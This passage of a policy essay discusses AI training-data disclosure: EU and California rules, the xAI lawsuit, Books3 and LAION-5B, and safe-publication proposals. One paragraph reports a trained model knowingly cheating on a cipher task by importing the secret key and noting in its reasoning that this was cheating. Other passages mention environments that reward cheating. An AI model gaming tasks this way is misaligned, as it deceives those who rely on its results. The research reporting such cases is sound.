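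Byrne's reasoning is sound, because a few MPs reading a document in private wouldn't speed up anyone's capability development unless it leaked. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but the letter doesn't mention them, and METR's staff had already seen the material.

### Does safety research speed up too?

Supporters of publication argue that if wider knowledge of methods speeds up research, it should speed up safety research as well. The repairs to Tmax show that the same work can advance both safety and capabilities. Stronger verifiers left fewer ways to cheat and also raised the 9B model's score on the lighter version of Terminal-Bench from 59.8% to 65.6%. Publishing such repairs makes them available to capability researchers as well as safety researchers.

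The published Tmax models are also useful for studying cheating. In one test, the trained 9B model was supposed to break a cipher. Instead, it imported the secret key, wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, and submitted the answer anyway, which scored zero. Ivison and colleagues found two such cases in a light check. They did not investigate how their training relates to this behaviour, but other researchers can now download everything they need to study this.

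What matters is which kind of research speeds up more. Suppose the leading developer will reach some dangerous level of capability in T months. A release makes that developer c times as fast and safety research s times as fast. Then:

safety work done in time, in months at today's pace = T × s ÷ c

If the leading developer would reach a given capability level in 24 months without publication (T = 24), and publication makes safety research 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5) and the leader's capability development 1.2 times as fast (c = 1.2), safety researchers get 30 months' worth of work done before the leader reaches that level, instead of 24. If s is only 1.1, they get 22 months' worth done. Publishing helps when s is greater than c. A release that only lets followers catch up leaves c at 1, because it doesn't speed up the leader. However, this calculation leaves out the possibility that close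 followers push the leader to skip safety work.

For public environments, c is probably close to 1, but much of the outside research on reward hacking would have been impossible without them. The reverse could easily be true for the evidence that Anthropic redacted, since the companies best placed to use it are Anthropic's competitors. These are guesses, because nobody has measured s or c for any release.

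A staggered release would give better evidence of whether publication speeds up capability development. A developer with forty comparable sets of environments could publish twenty, chosen at random, and give the rest only to approved safety researchers for a year. Evaluators would then compare how much other developers' models improved on the skills each half trains, and how many faults outsiders found and fixed in each. The results would still miss closed companies that use public data without disclosing it. An evaluator with access like METR's could ask them, in confidence, what share of their training tasks came from public sources and how their models' performance changed when they left those tasks out of training.

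## What the law requires developers to disclose, and what deters them

Under the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, a company that keeps its training data private may still have to publish a description of it. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for copyright holders, consumers and people whose personal details end up in the data, so safety researchers get the information those groups need. Publishing the data itself is voluntary and can carry more legal risk than keeping it secret.

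### The European Union's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, developers who put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content. For models already on the market by then, the deadline is August 2027. The form for this summary, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers every stage of training.

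| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one; a general description of the rest |
| Websites the developer crawled | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (for small companies, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer) |
| Licensed data | Whether there was any, and whether it was text, images, audio or video |
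| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which products |
| Text written by AI models | The names of those models if they are on the market, otherwise a description |
| Anything else, such as examples labelled by people | A description |

Developers must also explain how they respected websites' opt-outs from data mining and how they removed illegal material. They don't have to list individual works or give the proportions of the data mix, which the Commission treats as commercially sensitive. They report the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens and a corpus of 2 billion.

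The definition of a "large" public dataset matters more for safety. A dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. For a model trained on the published Olmo 3 data, which has roughly 6 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 180 billion tokens. The company wouldn't have to name the 100-billion-token midtraining mix, let alone the Dolci preference pairs. Yet most of the faults that outsiders have traced came from small datasets. For example, about 250 questions were enough to teach Tülu 3 to deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod.

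The list of domains also has a large gap, because it covers only websites that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. A Common Crawl snapshot counts as a public dataset, so a company that uses one can link to it and describe in general terms how it chose the pages.

### Open-source models, the largest models, and enforcement

The AI Act also requires developers to produce technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build products on the model. These documents are more detailed than the public summary, and the public doesn't see them. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence, with its weights and a description of its architecture, don't have to produce either. They still need a copyright policy and the public summary, because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data.

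This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. For the larger Olmo 3, that is 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold.

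Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

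The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes the Office as very cooperative before August. The Office now expects developers to have their documents ready, and it asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement.

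Under the current rules, the Office may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but even a much larger Office wouldn't check whether particular works were in the training data. A company that left out an embarrassing dataset would mostly have to worry about leaks and lawsuits, since nobody outside the company can yet prove what a large model trained on.

### California's AB 2013 and the case against it

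AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, lists 12 topics that a developer's summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, copyright, personal information, cleaning, dates of collection, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law applies to generative AI, free or paid, that was released since 2022 and that Californians can use. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies such a system, including by fine-tuning.

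The law has no general exemption for small developers or open weights, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A student who fine-tuned Olmo and offered the result to the public would apparently have to provide the same kind of summary as OpenAI. The law doesn't set its own penalties, but a legislative analysis suggested that California could enforce it through its unfair competition law.

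It is unclear how much detail a summary needs. Legislators replaced an earlier draft's requirement for a "description of each dataset" with a "high-level summary of the datasets". The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup argues that one collective summary may defeat the law's purpose, since a bare list of sources wouldn't show who supplied which dataset.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI argues in its complaint that training datasets are valuable because they are secret. It calls forced disclosure an unconstitutional taking of its property. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, and that the exemption for military and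 security systems favours some ideas over others.

The free-speech claim depends largely on which test the courts apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- *Strict scrutiny* requires a compelling public interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.
- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
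- *Zauderer review*, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is the easiest to pass. It covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because people can use them to compare models, and he applied the intermediate test. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

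xAI says even a partial list of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source, but California replies that the company hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI has also already published a summary, which Popular AI describes as naming broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. If that is enough to comply, the law threatens very few secrets, though it also tells the public very little.

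The ruling could affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for other existing and future disclosure laws. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to make developers disclose facts rather than judgments, and to connect those facts to the product. By that reasoning, a rule requiring developers to list their RL environments would be easier to defend than one requiring them to assess whether the environments encourage cheating. But Bernal's reasoning relied on people comparing products, and few customers would use information about verifiers to choose a chatbot. A law written mainly for safety researchers may therefore be harder to defend than one written for consumers.

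### Whether any rule covers RL environments

Neither law mentions RL environments. The European form covers AI feedback in reinforcement learning under "synthetic data" and human feedback under "other sources". California counts testing and fine-tuning as training, but its 12 disclosure topics all concern datasets. A regulator could reasonably treat a collection of task texts as a dataset. In the calendar bug example, the dataset would include the bug report and perhaps the library's code, but probably not the twelve tests or the rule that turns their results into a reward.

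The confidential documentation required by the AI Act comes closer to covering environments. It must describe the training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for, and the AI Office can request it. A determined official could use this to ask about verifiers, although the answer would stay private and most open-source developers are exempt. In the US, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for high-impact models. The rules would cover training methods as well as data sources, so they could include environments.

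A disclosure rule could be useful without exposing anything secret. If developers had to name the public environments they trained on, people could see which models had trained on SWE-smith or R2E-Gym, whose training data includes wrong fixes that passed the tests. For private environments, a developer could state the number of tasks, the kinds of skill they reward, and how often a named model cheated when used to attack them.

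### What the filed summaries contain

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for every European summary published by January 2026. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Enforcement was still seven months away, and Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working out what the rules required. The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft hadn't labelled as a summary. They scored all five documents against 242 criteria.

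| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document left out whole sections and answered one question about public data by saying that the company follows the law on personal information. Bria got full marks in most sections with little detail because it reported using only licensed data, and the form requires almost nothing about licensed data. The scores measure how well developers filled in the form, so a developer can score highly while telling readers little about its model.

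A good summary could still help a safety researcher in three ways. The researcher can download the large public datasets it names and search them for a suspected cause. The names of the models that wrote synthetic data suggest which habits the new model might have copied. The description of the filters for illegal content shows what the developer at least tried to remove. For Apertus, however, the data was already available in much more detail. Summaries would add most for closed models, but those summaries were missing.

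Suppose the developer of a closed model had made the same mistake as in Dolci and kept its preference data secret. A complete European summary would name the large and small models that wrote the responses, if both were on the market. It wouldn't mention that the developer always marked the large model's response as better, which is probably why the model trained on this data learned to comply with harmful requests.

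OpenAI's California summary is even vaguer, and nobody could use it to trace a model's faults to its training data. According to Popular AI, it covers the company's systems together and groups the data into public material, partners' data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018.

### Books3 and the cost of being specific

More detailed disclosure can become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2020 EleutherAI published the Pile, the corpus on which it later trained its Pythia models. One part, Books3, contained nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama model named Books3 as a source. That July, a group of authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta and cited the paper. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from public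 sources. The dates are too close to show that the lawsuit caused the change, but other developers could still conclude that naming their sources might expose them to lawsuits.

In August 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 taken down from its main host. Soon afterwards The Atlantic published a searchable index so writers could check for their own books. The removal made Pythia harder to study, because an outsider who wants to repeat the original training now needs an unofficial copy of the data. Zingg and colleagues report that RedPajama, another public corpus, also lost its books section.

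Anthropic had also disclosed that it used the Pile, and three authors sued it in 2024. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, which US law allows without permission, but that keeping a library of more than seven million pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or $3,000 each. Those books came from two other pirate libraries, not from Books3. The public dataset gave the authors a reason to sue, but the largest cost came from data that Anthropic hadn't published.

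The same week, another judge ruled that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him. Thirteen authors have since asked for permission to appeal, pointing out that courts already disagree on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In an appeal by programmers over code from GitHub, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because they hadn't properly raised a claim about AI inputs, Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports. The appeal could have helped people who build coding environments from public projects.

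Winning on fair use wouldn't fully protect an open developer, because giving everyone a copy of a book is a separate act from training on it. A closed developer only trains on the book, and plaintiffs have to work much harder to prove even that. In another case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, over 17 years, that it had trained on. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge called this "rather fanciful". If Meta had published its corpus, the magazine's lawyers could have searched it themselves in an afternoon.

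Zingg and colleagues say that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. They add that an open model used by a government might attract more scrutiny and so more lawsuits. Developers have a perverse incentive to withhold their data, because if two of them train on the same text, the one that discloses it faces a greater risk of being sued.

### LAION-5B and what inspection found

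Inspection can also stop harm that secrecy would have hidden. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images with their captions. Developers trained several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained more than 3,200 suspected links to child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. Because viewing the images would have been illegal, Thiel compared their digital fingerprints with databases of known material and had a Canadian child-protection centre check the results.

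LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links (about one in 2.6 million) that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Anyone who held the old dataset could compare the two versions to clean it, but the same comparison could help someone find the illegal images. To prevent this, LAION also removed a far larger number of harmless links. The new version is more than 300 million links shorter, so the difference between the two doesn't identify the links to illegal images. A developer who removes documents on pathogens could do the same, although this works less well if readers can easily tell the harmless documents from the rest.

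The correction didn't reach models already trained on the old list, and nobody outside the companies knows whether closed image datasets of similar size contain the same material. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in the xAI case warning that undisclosed data can hide illegal material, personal information and contamination. However, AB 2013 wouldn't have exposed the LAION links, because a summary would have accurately described the dataset as billions of captioned images from the web.

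Personal data raises a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2025, Rachel Hong and colleagues checked 0.1% of CommonPool, another public set of image links, and found credit cards, passports and job applications. People can find their own data in a published dataset and ask for its removal, which they can't easily do with a secret one. But publication also exposes their details to strangers, and correcting the dataset later doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

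### Safer data and what it costs

Developers who want to publish have tried several ways to reduce the risk. The simplest is to publish most of the data and withhold the rest, as NVIDIA does. This lets them train on good proprietary text whose owners would never agree to its release. But researchers don't get the part that is hardest to obtain elsewhere, and they can't rule it out as the source of a fault in the model.

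EleutherAI and its partners took a stricter approach with the Common Pile, released in June 2025. It contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and code. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained with similar computing power on less restricted data.

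So at a fixed and fairly small training budget, using only openly licensed text did little harm to performance. But the supply of such text is limited, and Alibaba trained its much stronger Qwen 3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Openly licensed text is also unrepresentative of human writing. The Common Pile models did well on knowledge and code but worse on some tests of everyday common sense. That fits the finding that Olmo 3's social reasoning draws on fiction and writing about social life, much of which is still in copyright. Licences can also be wrong, since people sometimes upload others' work under an open licence.

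Apertus was trained on ordinary web text, but its team followed stricter rules than most developers do. The team took the opt-outs that websites had posted by January 2025 and applied them to older crawls as well, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They also replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and similar details, and used a training method that ignores a small share of the tokens so that the model is less likely to reproduce long passages verbatim.

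Some of the same Swiss researchers measured the effect of the opt-outs by training 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the excluded websites. General knowledge hardly declined, but the models did worse on biomedical subjects when the major scientific publishers were excluded. No version of Apertus was trained without its rules for comparison, so their combined effect on a large model is unknown. The loss in performance will probably grow as more websites opt out. Zingg and colleagues also caution that methods for removing sensitive text and preventing recitation are imperfect and may not satisfy a court.

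### Public, confidential or voluntary?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that AI companies shouldn't decide what the public learns about them. By contrast, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025) welcomes the delay of another California bill, which would have made developers document the copyrighted works they used. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the bill as a threat to small developers. Both groups defend free expression, so the dispute isn't simply between companies and civil liberties advocates.

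Mullin's concern is reasonable because a university, unlike a large company, can't pay people to investigate who owns billions of documents. The European form partly addresses this by shortening the domain list for small companies. A better rule would let open developers substitute the published dataset for most of the summary, since readers can learn more from the dataset than from any description of it.

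Purely voluntary disclosure has a poor record. Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in 2025, and the largest developers weren't early to file European summaries. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would protect trade secrets and might raise fewer free-speech problems in the US. It would also make sense for hazardous data and for verifiers that developers still use. But a regulator with 36 people in Brussels is unlikely to find what dozens of outside researchers found in the Olmo data, particularly the faults nobody was looking for.

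A sensible rule would require developers to publish the names of their datasets, teacher models and environments, and to give regulators the data proportions and the verifiers in confidence. Independent researchers could then apply to examine the confidential material. This arrangement would help researchers decide where to look, but it wouldn't replace open data, which anyone can search on a hunch.

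### Protecting people who publish

Mandatory summaries don't remove the legal risk of publishing the data itself. EU law does let research organisations copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for information, and copyright owners can't opt out. In 2024 a Hamburg court used this exception to reject a photographer's claim against LAION, which had downloaded a photo to check it against its caption. But LAION published links to photos rather than the photos themselves. The exception doesn't give researchers a general right to distribute copies, so it favours publishing lists of web addresses over publishing the text itself.

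A broader shield could follow the US rule for websites that host users' uploads, which can avoid copyright damages if they remove infringing material after a complaint. A non-profit that published a training corpus would get similar protection if it screened for illegal images and personal data, respected opt-outs and fixed mistakes promptly. Copyright owners can reasonably object that companies could use researchers to launder data. Stability AI, for instance, helped fund LAION and then backed an image generator trained on LAION's dataset. The shield should therefore protect only the publisher, not a company that trains a commercial model on the corpus.

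Even then, a free copy of a recent novel could reduce its author's sales, whatever the researchers intended. Whole books still in copyright are probably better kept on a secure server. The case for protection is much stronger for web pages that anyone can already read. The conditions would need careful wording, because if dataset publishers lost protection by learning about a problem, their safest choice would be not to look for one. The law should therefore require a search and protect those who report what they find.
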